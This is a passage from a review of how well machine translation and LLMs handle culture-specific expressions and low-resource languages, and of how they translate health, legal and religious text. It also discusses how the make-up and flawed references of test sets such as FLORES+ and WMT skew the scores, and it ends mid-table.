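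This overstates what the models know, since picking the right answer from four options is easier than producing it, and a random guess is right a quarter of the time. Still, the researchers recovered some of the loss with a two-step procedure in which the model draws on its knowledge of the item before translating. On sentences where the models had answered correctly, contextual accuracy rose by 0.16 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.32 for Qwen2.5-32B, but did not improve for a small Llama model.

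Retranslating the worst sentences also gave mixed results. The researchers had five strong models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2, retranslate their lowest-scoring sentences twice. In 42% to 51% of the cases with low contextual accuracy, all three attempts scored 3 or below. In the rest, at least one new translation was better, so the model may already have been able to translate the item, though some improvements could be noise in the judge's scores.

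Letting a model reason before it translates helps only a little. Average scores for four Qwen3 models and the translation model Seed-X rose by 0.09 to 0.18 points out of 7, mostly because the translations became more faithful. Naturalness improved least. The gain is probably real, because all five models showed it, but turning off the randomness in GPT-4o's output raised its average by a similar amount, 0.15 points, from 4.96 to 5.11.

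Wang and Di found that reasoning did not consistently improve scores in Japanese. Qwen3 scored 3.65 with reasoning and 3.30 without it, but DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, scored 3.37 and its ordinary model, V3, scored 3.83. The two DeepSeek models differ in more than reasoning, so the Qwen3 comparison is better evidence of the effect of reasoning. Reasoning models also added more material that wasn't in the source.

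### Seven ways to lose the meaning

Han and colleagues offer the most detailed classification of such errors. Their test set, CulT-Eval, contains 7,959 Chinese passages with English translations, drawn from literature, film subtitles, news and official publications. GPT-5 searched the texts for culture-specific expressions, and annotators checked the results and wrote a one-sentence explanation of each expression. Idioms, proverbs and other figurative language make up 32% of the test set.

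The table illustrates their seven types of error with *bùkě jiùyào* and with outputs from Wang and Di's study. Asterisks mark invented examples.

| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Omission | "My father often talked about my childhood"* |
| Literal translation | A Chinese phrase for heaping praise, "praise three, commend four", becomes a report that three people received praise and four received commendation (DeepSeek-V3) |
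| Wrong sense | "I was raised without medicine" |
| Loss of cultural colour | Someone whom everybody wants, in Chinese a "fragrant bun", becomes "a popular person" (Claude Sonnet 4) |
| Misleading substitute | "Even a clever wife can't make porridge without rice" becomes "Without capital, you can't do business" (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| Change in social meaning | A maid addresses her mistress as an equal* |
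| Added interpretation | "My father, like all Confucian fathers, thought me a lost cause"* |

The first three are clearly errors, but whether the others count as errors depends on the purpose of the translation. DeepSeek-R1 replaced the porridge proverb with a Japanese one, "You can't wave a sleeve you don't have". Wang and Di accept this as functionally equivalent but object to Gemini's business version, although Japanese speakers also tend to use the sleeve proverb about money. Ito kept the fragrant bun and added a note in brackets that it means a popular person, while GPT-4.1 used a Japanese idiom for someone in great demand. Wang and Di prefer Ito's solution because it preserves the Chinese image, but a reader who wants an uninterrupted story might prefer GPT-4.1's.

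Wang and Di classify most of the model translations as adapted to Japanese expectations, while Yuan and colleagues find that LLMs lean towards semantic translation, which stays close to the source. Both findings could hold because the studies measured different things. Wang and Di labelled each translation directly, while Yuan and colleagues compared a model's usual output with what it wrote when told to stay close to the source or to adapt. A model that normally adapts a good deal could adapt even more when told to, so its usual output might still be closer to its semantic version.

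### Raters who want different things

Sixteen Chinese and Japanese raters scored the Japanese translations. Half of each nationality were graduate students and half were professors. The professors were generally stricter. Students and professors disagreed most about readability, which only the Japanese raters scored. The students gave Ito's translation an average of 3.70 for readability, and the professors gave it 4.52. The students found some of the machine translations more readable than Ito's.

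Interviews afterwards showed that the students had rewarded prose that was easy to follow, while the professors wanted the language to suit an 18th-century novel. The students liked the models' fairly colloquial Japanese. When judging how well a translation handled culture, Chinese raters cared more about faithfulness to the Chinese original, while Japanese raters cared more about whether the translation suited Japanese readers.

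All four groups of raters ranked the eight models in roughly the same order, so the raters' backgrounds mattered less when they compared models with one another. Comparing the models with Ito is harder because the readability result varies by rater group. The student raters had also helped select the passages from an edition that contains Ito's translation, so they may have recognised it.

Even with similar training, the two professional annotators for CanMT, who each scored 100 translations in each direction, agreed only moderately. They agreed most on fidelity and least on naturalness and cultural adaptation. GPT-5-nano, tested as a judge, agreed with the annotators about as well as they agreed with each other. But its task was easier because the researchers had first excluded translations on which the annotators' scores differed by more than two points.

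*Be My Cheese?* uses two measures of agreement, Krippendorff's α and Gwet's AC2. Both are 1 when agreement is perfect and around 0 when it is no better than chance, but they correct for chance differently.

| Ratings of | Krippendorff's α | Gwet's AC2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural concepts | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| Idioms | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Holidays | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Puns | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| All phrases in Hindi | 0.27 | 0.64 |
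| All phrases in Afrikaans | 0.50 | 0.15 |

Raters agreed least about puns as measured by α, but least about idioms as measured by AC2. The Hindi raters were among the most divided of the 15 groups by α, but agreed the most by AC2. One reason for the difference is that α can be low when nearly all translations get similar scores, even if the raters seldom differ by much. The paper suggests that agreement was low in some languages because raters there interpreted the culture differently, but the two measures don't identify the same languages as having low agreement. It is safer to conclude that agreement about figurative language was modest at best by either measure.

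### Scoring the expression instead of the sentence

Standard metrics can miss a mistranslated idiom because the rest of the sentence still matches the reference. Han and colleagues therefore propose ACRE, which scores only the cultural expression:

ACRE = validity × (a × fidelity + b × clarity)

An LLM first compares the translation with the annotators' explanation of the expression. Validity is 1 if the meaning is right and 0 otherwise, so a fluent but wrong translation scores 0. Two further prompts then rate fidelity and clarity from 1 to 5. The weights a and b and the instructions for fidelity depend on the kind of expression. The translated name of an institution must refer to the same thing, while a translated idiom may use different words if the effect is the same.

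ACRE's scores correlated at 0.68 with human judgements of whether the expression was translated correctly, compared with 0.45 for COMET and 0.30 for BLEU. The comparison favours ACRE, since the other metrics score whole sentences without using an explanation of the expression. In a separate test on one model's output, ACRE's correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.62 without the explanations. Using ACRE on another language would therefore require people to write an explanation for every expression.

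The method also favours one side in the dispute over style. Its clarity score rewards short explanations in the text, such as "Kang, a heated brick bed", while its list of errors includes adding cultural background. The human judgements it is meant to match are open to question. For a person who yields to persuasion but resists pressure, the reference translation is "amenable to coaxing but not coercion". The paper gives "better to persuasion than force" as a failed translation, but the two seem to mean much the same.

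Han and colleagues report that LLMs convey more of these expressions correctly than dedicated translation systems do, but their tables contain dashes in place of scores, so the size of the difference is unknown.

General LLM judges may also be less reliable on literary text than on ordinary text. Wang and Di had GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro score the Japanese translations without a reference translation. The two judges' rankings of the eight models agreed only weakly with the human ranking, and their scores for single passages were nearly useless. A reference helps somewhat, raising the judge's agreement with people in CanMT by 0.02 to 0.05, depending on the criterion.

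### Whether the pattern holds in other languages

In both CanMT and the Japanese study, geography and ecology score high, while idioms and customs score low. Material culture ranks first in the Japanese study but third of five in CanMT. Japanese writers can often keep the Chinese characters for an object, which may make objects easier to translate. CanMT also counts weights and measures as material culture, and the researchers found that even strong models often made mistakes with units.

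Shared traditions can also make religious references easier to translate. When a character in a Chinese story mentions the court of the underworld, Japanese has a ready equivalent because King Yama judges the dead in both traditions. English has no equivalent as close, and "Hades" would wrongly suggest Greek mythology. A low score for religious items in one language pair therefore doesn't imply a low score in another.

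CanMT covers five languages, but it combines all 12 translation directions in its score for each kind of item. The mix of items varies between source languages. In the study's lists, idioms and similar expressions make up 34% of the Chinese items and geography and ecology 5%, compared with 22% and 14% of the Japanese items. Some of the gap in scores between idioms and place names could therefore come from differences between books or translation directions.

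*Be My Cheese?* uses the same English phrases for all 15 languages, which makes for a better comparison. It reports that languages with low overall scores did especially badly on idioms and puns, even when the models had attempted a translation. Its ranking of languages is less informative, because the statistical model used appears to treat a phrase left in English as worse than a serious mistranslation. Dutch ranks slightly below Swahili, although Dutch advertisements use plenty of English and a Dutch reader may well expect to see "Zoom call".

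Every translation direction in these four studies includes Chinese or English, and most of the languages have plenty of text. *Be My Cheese?* describes only Swahili, Urdu and Afrikaans as low-resource. Aya Expanse 8B scored between 0.15 and 0.32 out of 3 in these languages, but Cohere didn't design it for any of them. The studies translate into these three languages but not from them, so they measure how well a model explains an American joke to a Kenyan, not whether it understands a Swahili proverb.

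## Health, law, religion and everyday speech

Machine translation systems learn many low-resource languages from the Bible. They may therefore translate a leaflet about hand-washing badly, even though it contains few idioms, because it is a very different kind of text.

### Learning a language from scripture

*Context Volume Drives Performance* (2026) reports that biblical texts are often the only large digital resource for most of the world's 7,000 or more languages. Translators usually start with the New Testament, and a system trained only on that will lack many of the words in even the rest of the Bible. In an English version, 8.1% of the words in held-out New Testament passages were missing from the training vocabulary, compared with 25.9% in the Old Testament. A leaflet on malaria would presumably contain even more unknown words.

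Rowe, Gow-Smith and Hepple (2025), in *Limitations of Religious Data and the Importance of the Target Domain*, measured the effect of training on religious text for Guinea-Bissau Creole, which more than 90% of the country's people use. They trained small models on about 36,000 sentences from the Bible and a Jehovah's Witnesses magazine, paired with English or Portuguese. On 1,000 everyday sentences from a dictionary, the models averaged only 4.2 BLEU. Adding 300 to 600 everyday sentences to the training data raised the score by 4.0 to 6.7 points, though in some runs these sentences were repeated several times.

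Part of the improvement may come from the models learning the dictionary's style, since the added sentences and the test sentences came from the same dictionary. A native speaker who rated sample translations from the models trained with and without the added sentences found almost no difference. Rowe and colleagues suspect that both sets of translations were still too poor for a person to notice an improvement.

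In *From Priest to Doctor*, Marashian, Rice and colleagues (2024) tested how well a model trained on Bible verses could translate medical text. They started with a multilingual model that had not been trained on Croatian, Icelandic, Maltese or Polish, then trained it on verses in each. They used these languages to stand in for low-resource ones because medical test texts exist in them. The model's medical translations from English averaged 18 chrF. It translated an instruction for patients to use an eye ointment after any other eye medicine into Maltese text about another woman, who "should be punished in the end".

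The team got the best results with a simple method: they replaced each word in English medical sentences with its dictionary equivalent and trained the model on the resulting pairs. The average chrF score rose to 42, although the model dropped many word endings in Maltese and mistranslated "ointment" as "infusion". The dictionaries came largely from Google Translate, so a language that Google does not cover would need another source.

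### Law and conversation in Nheengatu

Quality can also vary sharply between kinds of text when hardly any of the training data is religious. For *The Constitution Speaks Nheengatu*, Carraro, Zevallos and colleagues (2026) collected 14,500 sentence pairs in Portuguese and Nheengatu, an Amazonian language with 6,000 to 10,000 speakers. Religious text makes up 0.2% of it. The collection's largest source is Brazil's constitution, which fifteen Indigenous translators put into Nheengatu over two years.

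The team fine-tuned NLLB on an early version of the collection, then on a later one with 3,408 more pairs, a third of them from recorded conversations. The table gives chrF++ scores for translation into Nheengatu.

| Kind of text | Before the addition | After the addition |
|---|---|---|
| Articles of the constitution | 29.9 | 30.0 |
| Dictionary examples and similar sentences | 60.7 | 60.0 |
| Conversation | 23.1 | 46.8 |

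Comparing the rows is risky because the legal passages are about four times as long as the conversational turns, and some of the dictionary sentences overlap with the training text. Within a row, the test sentences stay the same, so their difficulty cannot explain why the conversation score doubled while the others hardly moved. Part of the gain may come from spelling, because Nheengatu has no single written standard and the transcripts mark accents differently from all the other sources. A model that had never seen a transcript would therefore lose points even for correct words.

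In the legal text, by contrast, much of the remaining error involved terms such as "civil registry" and "death certificate", which the written sources translate inconsistently. The largest modern dictionary had a usable equivalent for only one of 54 problem terms. A larger model did not help. When the researchers supplied glossary entries with the source sentence, the model translated 57% of legal terms as expected, up from 48%. When they forced it to use the glossary terms, it produced more of them but also got stuck repeating itself in 16% of the affected sentences.

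Human translators face the same lack of settled terms, so much of the low legal score reflects the difficulty of the task rather than bias. This applies to any language whose speakers have had to deal with courts and ministries in a language other than their own.

### The same health text in different languages

Researchers need the same text in many languages to find out how much translation quality depends on the language within one subject area. At the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, technology companies, universities and the charity Translators without Borders translated 3,071 English sentences about the disease into 35 languages for *TICO-19* (Anastasopoulos, Cattelan and colleagues, 2020). For several of these languages, including Pashto, Tigrinya and Dinka, the team found neither a ready-made translation system nor public text to train one.

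For languages where the team had a translation system, scores for translation into English ranged from 1.2 BLEU for Marathi to 48.6 for Brazilian Portuguese, with Luganda at 5.6 and Zulu at 25.5. These scores are easier to compare than most because all the translations share one English reference, but the systems differed and are now six years old.

The sentences came from several kinds of source, including scientific articles and Wikipedia. The table gives BLEU scores for translation out of English.

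| English into | Scientific articles | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 41.7 | 30.1 |
| Zulu | 14.0 | 10.2 |
| Spanish | 49.9 | 48.7 |
| Swahili | 19.9 | 23.6 |
| French | 27.1 | 42.7 |

The scientific articles scored 12 points higher than Wikipedia in Chinese but 16 points lower in French, even though the English text is the same in every row. Medical science is therefore not harder for machines in every language. The reversal could come from the training data or from how individual translators wrote the references. Human translators found the scientific articles the hardest part. Those without medical training sometimes misunderstood the English and translated word for word.

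*AFRIDOC-MT* (Alabi, Azime and colleagues, 2025) compares two subject areas in five African languages. Professionals translated 10,000 English sentences from the World Health Organization (WHO) and 10,000 from a technology news site. The table shows GPT-4o's chrF scores, calculated over whole documents.

| Language | Health, from English | Technology, from English | Health, into English | Technology, into English |
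|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 79.8 | 75.3 | 78.1 | 74.4 |
| Zulu | 69.0 | 71.1 | 75.1 | 73.4 |
| Hausa | 64.2 | 65.2 | 66.5 | 69.1 |
| Amharic | 36.7 | 36.9 | 67.2 | 67.2 |
| Yoruba | 29.3 | 29.4 | 69.1 | 66.4 |

Scores vary by at most 4.5 points between subjects, but by up to 50 between languages. The language range is partly due to the metric, because each Amharic character stands for a whole syllable and Yoruba has accent marks that systems often leave out. For translation into English, where the references are identical, the range in health is only 12 points. But systems did have difficulty writing Yoruba. Human raters gave the older GPT-3.5 an average of 66.5 out of 100 for its Swahili health translations and 7.5 for its Yoruba ones.

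Suitable training text helped most where the scores were lowest. Fine-tuning a mid-sized NLLB model on part of the collection raised its score on health text from 45.1 to 61.5 in Yoruba and from 64.7 to 67.4 in Hausa.

Subject area has a larger effect on translation quality when texts are less alike than health and technology articles, which are both modern informative prose. *OpenWHO* (Merx, Suominen and colleagues, 2025) reports tests in Bulgarian, Serbian, Swahili, Tamil and Zulu. NLLB averaged 53.6 chrF++ on news and 43.0 on literature, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 54.8 and 50.7. Gemini had the whole document as context, which raised its score by 6.4 points on literature but only 1.2 on news.

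The same team also tested the models on a WHO course on hand hygiene. The models are unlikely to have trained on the course because it was behind a login. Gemini averaged 55.3 chrF++ in eight lower-resource languages, including Somali, Sinhala and Kazakh, compared with 50.5 for NLLB. It made fewer critical errors than NLLB but left out more. All the models scored 7 to 12 points higher in French, Russian and Spanish. This gap is small enough that differences between the languages' chrF++ scales might account for some of it.

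### Hospital instructions

Automatic scores do not show whether a mistake would matter to a patient. In *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions*, Taira, Kreger and colleagues (2021) asked 20 bilingual volunteers in Los Angeles to read translations of the same 20 phrases, each volunteer in one of seven languages, and explain what they meant. Google Translate kept the meaning in 94% of ratings for Spanish, 90% for Tagalog, about 82% for Korean and Chinese, 78% for Vietnamese, 68% for Farsi and 55% for Armenian. In an Armenian instruction about what patients could take for pain, it translated "ibuprofen" as "anti-tank missile".

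The Armenian figure comes from two volunteers, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 38% to 71%. Google has also changed its system since the tests, which ended in February 2020.

A larger study, *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025), used 34 sets of instructions that doctors at Seattle Children's Hospital had given to patients, divided into 148 sections. Professional translators and Microsoft's Azure AI Translator, a dedicated translation system, each translated every section into four languages. Other professionals scored the translations without knowing which ones the machine had produced. The table shows the share of sections with an error that could delay care, impair it or harm the patient.

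| Language | Machine | Professional |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% |
| Chinese | 52% | 20% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% |

A feeding tube was mistranslated as a "test tube", and patients recovering from surgery were told to expect "changes in poetry" instead of changes in sensation.

The professional translations make it possible to apply the earlier formula for bias. Between Somali and Spanish, the machine's error rates differ by 85 points and the professionals' by 6, leaving 79 points that the difficulty of the texts does not explain. Between Chinese and Spanish, the unexplained difference is 32 points. The same person scored both versions of each section, so a strict scorer in one language would have raised both the machine's and the professionals' error rates.

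A shortage of text may explain the Somali result but can hardly explain the Chinese one. Chinese grammar differs more from English than Spanish grammar does. The hospital had also adapted the Vietnamese system with 433 of its own documents, which may be why Vietnamese did better than Chinese. It could not adapt the Somali system because Microsoft did not offer the option.

The hospital considered a large language model (LLM) but chose the dedicated system, partly because staff feared that an LLM would invent content. Other studies suggest that LLMs are no worse than dedicated systems. In *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, Wu, Mackey and colleagues (2026) had three tools translate four sets of instructions into Albanian, Brazilian Portuguese and Vietnamese in September 2024. Google Translate and Microsoft Copilot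 each produced potentially harmful text in two of the four Albanian sets and one of the Portuguese sets. ChatGPT-4 produced none in its 12 translations, though with so few, its true rate could still be as high as one in five.

The review *Beyond translation* describes how Kong and colleagues (2025) tested ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate on discharge instructions. More than 90% of the Spanish and Chinese sentences were accurate. In Russian, about 89% of ChatGPT-4's sentences and 80% of Google Translate's were accurate, and up to 6% of the instruction sets contained potentially harmful errors. *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (2026) cites another study, in which ChatGPT and Google Translate did about as well as professionals in Spanish and Portuguese but made significantly more clinically important errors in Haitian Creole.

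In Spanish, the remaining problems can be fairly subtle. A pilot study of Claude Sonnet, *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (2026), found the translations clinically acceptable, though reviewers flagged one case because of a regional difference in vocabulary.

These studies all used written text. *Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters* (2026) tested spoken translation in real clinic conversations and found that clinically significant errors were common, although the sample was small. A voice app has to recognise words before translating them, so some of these errors may come from speech recognition rather than translation.

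None of these studies tracked what happened to patients after they went home. Their rates are based on reviewers' judgements of what an error might do, and some patients would have noticed errors such as confusing a feeding tube with a test tube.

### Courts, asylum claims and disasters

The evidence from law consists mostly of individual cases. In *United States v. Cruz-Zamora* (2018), a federal judge in Kansas threw out drug evidence because a state trooper had used Google Translate to ask a Spanish-speaking driver for permission to search his car. The Spanish question used *buscar*, "to look for", so it meant something closer to "Can I find the car?" The judge ruled that the driver had not validly agreed to a search.

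In 2023, the news site Rest of World reported on a Pashto speaker from Afghanistan who had been denied asylum by a US court. Her written statement did not match her interviews. A translator who later checked the documents found that an automated tool had changed "I" to "we", which made it seem that others were with her during an event she said she went through alone.

Such cases cannot be used to estimate how often machine translation goes wrong in legal settings, since correct translations rarely make the news. But they show that an error as small as "we" for "I", which would barely lower a metric score, can matter a great deal.

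Disasters often leave people without translation. After the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, survivors texted requests for help to a special number, sending up to 5,000 messages an hour. Most were in Haitian Creole, but the aid agencies worked mainly in English and French. Anastasopoulos and colleagues recount that Haitians abroad translated the messages and worked out where they came from. Microsoft and Google had Haitian Creole systems running within days to weeks, too late for the first messages.

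### Poor quality, unchecked use and no translation at all

Some of this harm comes from poor translation and some from using a translation that nobody has checked. Taira and colleagues met the second problem with their Farsi worksheet. Farsi runs right to left, but the text came out left to right, and the first volunteer could not read it. Anyone who reads Farsi would have spotted this immediately. The Kansas search is another example, since Spanish is among the languages machines translate best and any Spanish speaker could have corrected the question. In the Afghan case, the tool made a basic mistake in a language with little training text, and nobody who knew Pashto compared the two versions in time.

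Under the US Affordable Care Act, hospitals may not rely on machine translation without human review when accuracy is essential. The reviewer's workload depends on the language. To bring the machine's error rate in Seattle down to the professionals' rate, a reviewer would have had to fix 62% of the flawed sections in Chinese, 67% in Vietnamese and 86% in Somali. In Somali, 136 of the 148 sections were flawed, so translating them again from scratch would probably have been quicker. In Spanish, the machine's error rate already matched the professionals'.

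Review also takes time, and patients are often about to leave. Martos and colleagues report that hospitals can sometimes get a professional translation within two hours but usually wait several days. Many patients never get one. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which only 8% of patients who preferred another language received discharge instructions in it.

For a Spanish speaker, the alternative to a machine translation is often a sheet in English, and the machine translation is very probably better. *Beyond translation* cites evidence that any language assistance improves patients' understanding and how well they follow instructions, compared with improvised efforts. But that evidence doesn't show that a bad translation is better than none. A Somali speaker who can't read an English sheet knows they need to ask someone, but they may follow a Somali sheet that has an error in nearly every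 section.

Hospitals often have a third option, since most in the US can reach a qualified interpreter by phone. Taira and colleagues recommend giving the patient the instructions in English, having the interpreter go through them aloud, and then having the patient repeat them back. By this standard, a hospital that can reach a Somali interpreter has little reason to use a system like the one in Seattle for Somali.

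A rough translation can be useful in a disaster because there may be no interpreter. A rescuer who reads that people are trapped near a certain church can send help even if the grammar is wrong, and can text back to check. A mistranslated dose is more dangerous because the patient may follow it alone at home.

The balance also depends on which model people can get. The strongest LLMs of late 2026 are newer than the Seattle system and translate many lower-resource languages much better. But clinics with little money or a poor connection may have to run a small model on their own computer. *Safety That Does Not Transfer* (2026) compared five such models with one leading model on clinical questions in English and Hausa. Two Hausa speakers scored the 128 answers against Nigeria's treatment guidelines, with 2 for a correct answer and −1 for a harmful one. The small models' average fell from 1.57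 in English to −0.03 in Hausa. The leading model's fell only from 2.00 to 1.75, and none of its answers was harmful. The models were answering questions rather than translating, but a model that gives harmful medical answers in Hausa is unlikely to translate prescriptions into Hausa safely.

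## How the make-up of a test set changes the verdict

A clinic in Kano and a magazine publisher in London could test the same two translation systems and rightly choose different ones, because they translate different texts. A published average score may suit neither of them, because it depends on how many texts of each kind the test set contains, and the people who chose them were often limited by what was easy to find.

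### Two systems and two mixtures

Suppose system A scores 90 on texts about the United States and the United Kingdom and 60 on texts about other countries, while system B scores 84 and 72. If s is the share of American and British texts in the test set, then:

average = s × (score on American and British texts) + (1 − s) × (score on other texts)

| Share of American and British texts | System A | System B |
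|---|---|---|
| 80% | 84.0 | 81.6 |
| Two thirds | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| 40% | 72.0 | 76.8 |

Every row uses the same systems and scoring. A is 6 points better on American and British texts and B is 12 points better on the rest, so A wins only when American and British texts outnumber the others by more than two to one. A larger test set with the same proportions would make the averages more precise but wouldn't change the winner. A system that was better in both groups would win with any mixture, so the make-up of the test set is most likely to change the verdict when systems are similar in quality but have different strengths.

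Buyers should set s to the share in the texts they expect to translate. The publisher's share may be near 80%, so it should choose A. The clinic's leaflets are about Nigeria, so it should choose B. Someone studying bias needs the scores for each group, because a single average doesn't show that the gap between the groups is 30 points for A and 12 for B.

### The items CAMT could score

The mixture in a real test set is often a by-product of how its makers found the sentences. In CAMT, items from English-speaking countries such as the United States and the United Kingdom are the most numerous, because Yao and colleagues searched the English half of each sentence pair. Their search program also handles other languages, so searching the Hindi half instead might have found more Indian items.

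The sentences also had to exist in both languages already, which means someone had thought them worth translating. Yao and colleagues expect items without an established translation to be more common in ordinary text than in CAMT, because an item known only within one culture rarely appears in translated text.

The scoring narrows the selection further. CSI-Match can only score items that have a name in the target language on Wikidata.

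| English into | Items in CAMT | Items with a recorded name | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 794 | 730 | 92% |
| French | 2,213 | 1,130 | 51% |
| Spanish | 1,652 | 817 | 49% |
| Tamil | 695 | 118 | 17% |
| Hindi | 1,127 | 168 | 15% |
| Telugu | 695 | 66 | 9% |

The Chinese score therefore covers nearly every item and the Hindi score about one in seven. The items with a Hindi name are probably the better-known ones, since volunteers tend to add those first. If systems also translate well-known items better, the Hindi score is flattering and the Chinese score much less so. Yao and colleagues did not measure this, but an invented case shows how much it could matter. Suppose a system would score 80 on items with a recorded name and 40 on items without one, in both languages. Its published score would be 80 in both. If there were a way to score every item, the averages would be:

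Chinese: (730 × 80 + 64 × 40) / 794 = 77

Hindi: (168 × 80 + 959 × 40) / 1,127 = 46

The published scores would not show a gap of 31 points. The true effect may be much smaller, because many Hindi names may be missing only because there were too few volunteers to record them. In Chinese, GPT-3.5 beat the human reference almost as often on items without a recorded name as on items overall. But there were few such items, and the human translators may have struggled with them too, which would have made their translations easier to beat.

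### Finding out which countries a test set covers

Reweighting a test set by country requires knowing which country each text is about, and most datasets don't record this. *AtlasNLP* (2026), a catalogue of datasets for language technology, could not establish a represented country for 9,956 of its 13,462 main records, or 74%. It did not infer a country from the language alone for languages spread over many countries, such as English, Arabic and Swahili. Among the Chinese-language records that named a country, 89.2% belonged to China. A good result "in Chinese" may therefore be weak evidence of quality on texts from Singapore.

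*Dataset Geography* (2021) describes an automatic method that can fill in some of the missing information. It finds the named entities in a dataset, looks them up on Wikidata and counts the countries they are linked to, so a sentence that mentions Ibadan would count towards Nigeria. The method assumes that people mostly write about local people, places and events, and that names are enough to show this. A sentence about eating amala at home might not count towards any country. Names missing from Wikidata would also be left out, so the method probably undercounts some of the same places as CAMT. It should still be accurate enough to show whether a test set is closer to 80% or 40% American and British.

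### Fifty sentences of FLORES+

A test set can also favour some systems because of faults in its references. Taguchi and colleagues looked for such faults in FLORES+ by having one native speaker each of Japanese, Asante Twi (spoken in Ghana), South Azerbaijani (spoken mainly in Iran) and Jinghpaw recheck 50 translations. The dataset's makers gave no formula for their 90% standard, so the team calculated two scores. The first gives a sentence full marks if it is correct, two thirds for a minor error, one third for a major error and nothing for a critical error. The second is the version of MQM that deducts points per word.

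| Language | Correct sentences, of 50 | Sentences with a critical error | Score by sentence | MQM score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 34 | 4 | 76 | 83 |
| Asante Twi | 27 | 0 | 70 | 94 |
| South Azerbaijani | 12 | 1 | 64 | 86 |
| Jinghpaw | 1 | 13 | 40 | 71 |

Whether the Twi translations meet the promised standard depends entirely on the formula. The sample is also small and not random, since the annotators checked only the first 50 sentences of the dataset. Each language had only one annotator, so it is impossible to tell whether a translation was bad or the annotator was strict. The South Azerbaijani annotator marked spelling errors in 29 sentences. Many of these errors probably involve an invisible character that keeps certain letters from joining, and writers of the language do not all follow the same spelling rules.

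Strictness is a less likely explanation for the Jinghpaw result. In one English sentence, the police ask protesters to move back on to the pavement because traffic is building up. In the Jinghpaw reference translation, they tell people to organise the houses that are blocking the way. A system that translated the English correctly would lose points for differing from the reference.

Some of the English sentences would be hard for anyone to translate. Jinghpaw has no native word for the season "spring", because Kachin State, where the language is spoken, does not have four seasons. It also has no widely accepted term for a goal in football or a pit stop in motor racing. The Twi and Jinghpaw annotators both had trouble translating "season" in the sporting sense. A low score on such sentences is poor evidence of how well a system would translate a conversation between neighbours.

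### Copying the names

Taguchi and colleagues also suspected that systems could earn points on FLORES+ just by copying names. They had GPT-4o pick out the names in each English sentence, used these as the whole "translation", and added the word "dummy" 50 times so that BLEU would not penalise the output for being short. The average BLEU score was 0.29 over the languages written in Latin letters.

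The paper does not state the scale beside this figure. BLEU scores sometimes run from 0 to 1, and on that scale 0.29 would be a respectable score for a real system. But the team used software that multiplies scores by 100, so the figure is 0.29 out of 100. Arithmetic confirms this, because with 50 dummy words in the output, a score of 29 out of 100 would require more than 20 matching words from names in a typical sentence.

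A score of 0.29 out of 100 is close to zero, and part of it comes from the software, which substitutes a small number when it finds no matching sequences of a given length. The result therefore only weakly supports the paper's claim that copying names earns a "non-trivial" score. The test doesn't show that names are unimportant either, because the dummy words lower the score, and in a real translation a correct name also completes longer matching sequences with the words around it. Measuring how much names contribute would require comparing the scores of real translations with the names right and with the names wrong.

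### Which Jinghpaw system is better

The team's training experiment gives stronger evidence because it produced a real reversal. The researchers fine-tuned NLLB on several sets of Jinghpaw text and tested it on three others: recorded folktales and histories, dialogues from a language textbook, and FLORES+. The table gives BLEU scores for the 1.3-billion-parameter version when translating from English.

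| Extra training text | Stories | Dialogue | FLORES+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | 17.0 | 11.0 |
| 3,151 dictionary examples | 4.5 | 20.2 | 6.1 |
| 38,113 sentences from stories | 12.2 | 24.4 | 2.3 |
| Both, plus 121,081 filtered pairs from the NLLB collection | 12.8 | 23.0 | 3.6 |

The original model scores nearly five times as high as the story-trained model on FLORES+, but clearly lower on the other two test sets. If an evaluator averaged BLEU scores over a mixture of stories and FLORES+, the original model would win only if FLORES+ made up more than about 48% of the mixture. The same reversal occurred in translation into English, where training on stories raised the score from 2.3 to 13.0 on stories and lowered it from 14.0 to 5.5 on FLORES+.

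The stories are not a neutral test either, because the training and test sentences come from the same collection and the model may have learned its storytellers' habits. The dialogues come from a different book, so the gain there is better evidence of a real improvement, although there are only 222 of them. The drop on FLORES+ is harder to interpret. Training on folktales may well have made the model worse at translating news, but the score may also have dropped because the model stopped producing the kind of Jinghpaw found in faulty references. Scores also fell for translation into English, where the references are the original English sentences, which suggests that some of the loss is real. But any faulty Jinghpaw is then in the source text, where it could still affect the scores.

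Taguchi and colleagues recommend that future test sets use less specialised sentences, depend less on names and avoid content centred on English-speaking cultures. These changes would test more fairly how well a system handles Jinghpaw grammar and vocabulary. But a test set with few names and only culturally neutral content could not detect the kind of difference between countries that *Cultivar* found.

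### When the source text is itself a translation

In most translation directions, FLORES+ also tests systems on source text that is already a translation. Such text, which researchers call translationese, tends to be simpler, more standardised and more explicit than text written from scratch, and it keeps traces of the language it was translated from.

For several years, the WMT test sets were half translationese. To test translation between Chinese and English in 2017, the organisers had 1,000 Chinese sentences translated into English and 1,001 English sentences translated into Chinese. They used all 2,001 pairs in both directions, which halved the cost. *The Effect of Translationese in Machine Translation Test Sets* (Zhang and Toral, 2019) separated the two halves for 17 directions and three years of results. People had rated the output from 0 to 100 on how closely its meaning matched the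 reference. The table gives the best system's score on each half in 2018.

| Direction | Original source text | Translated source text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian into English | 80.9 | 81.0 | 0.1 |
| English into German | 83.6 | 87.4 | 3.8 |
| English into Chinese | 76.7 | 83.0 | 6.3 |
| English into Estonian | 60.8 | 68.8 | 8.0 |
| English into Czech | 60.6 | 74.4 | 13.8 |
| English into Finnish | 57.0 | 72.7 | 15.7 |

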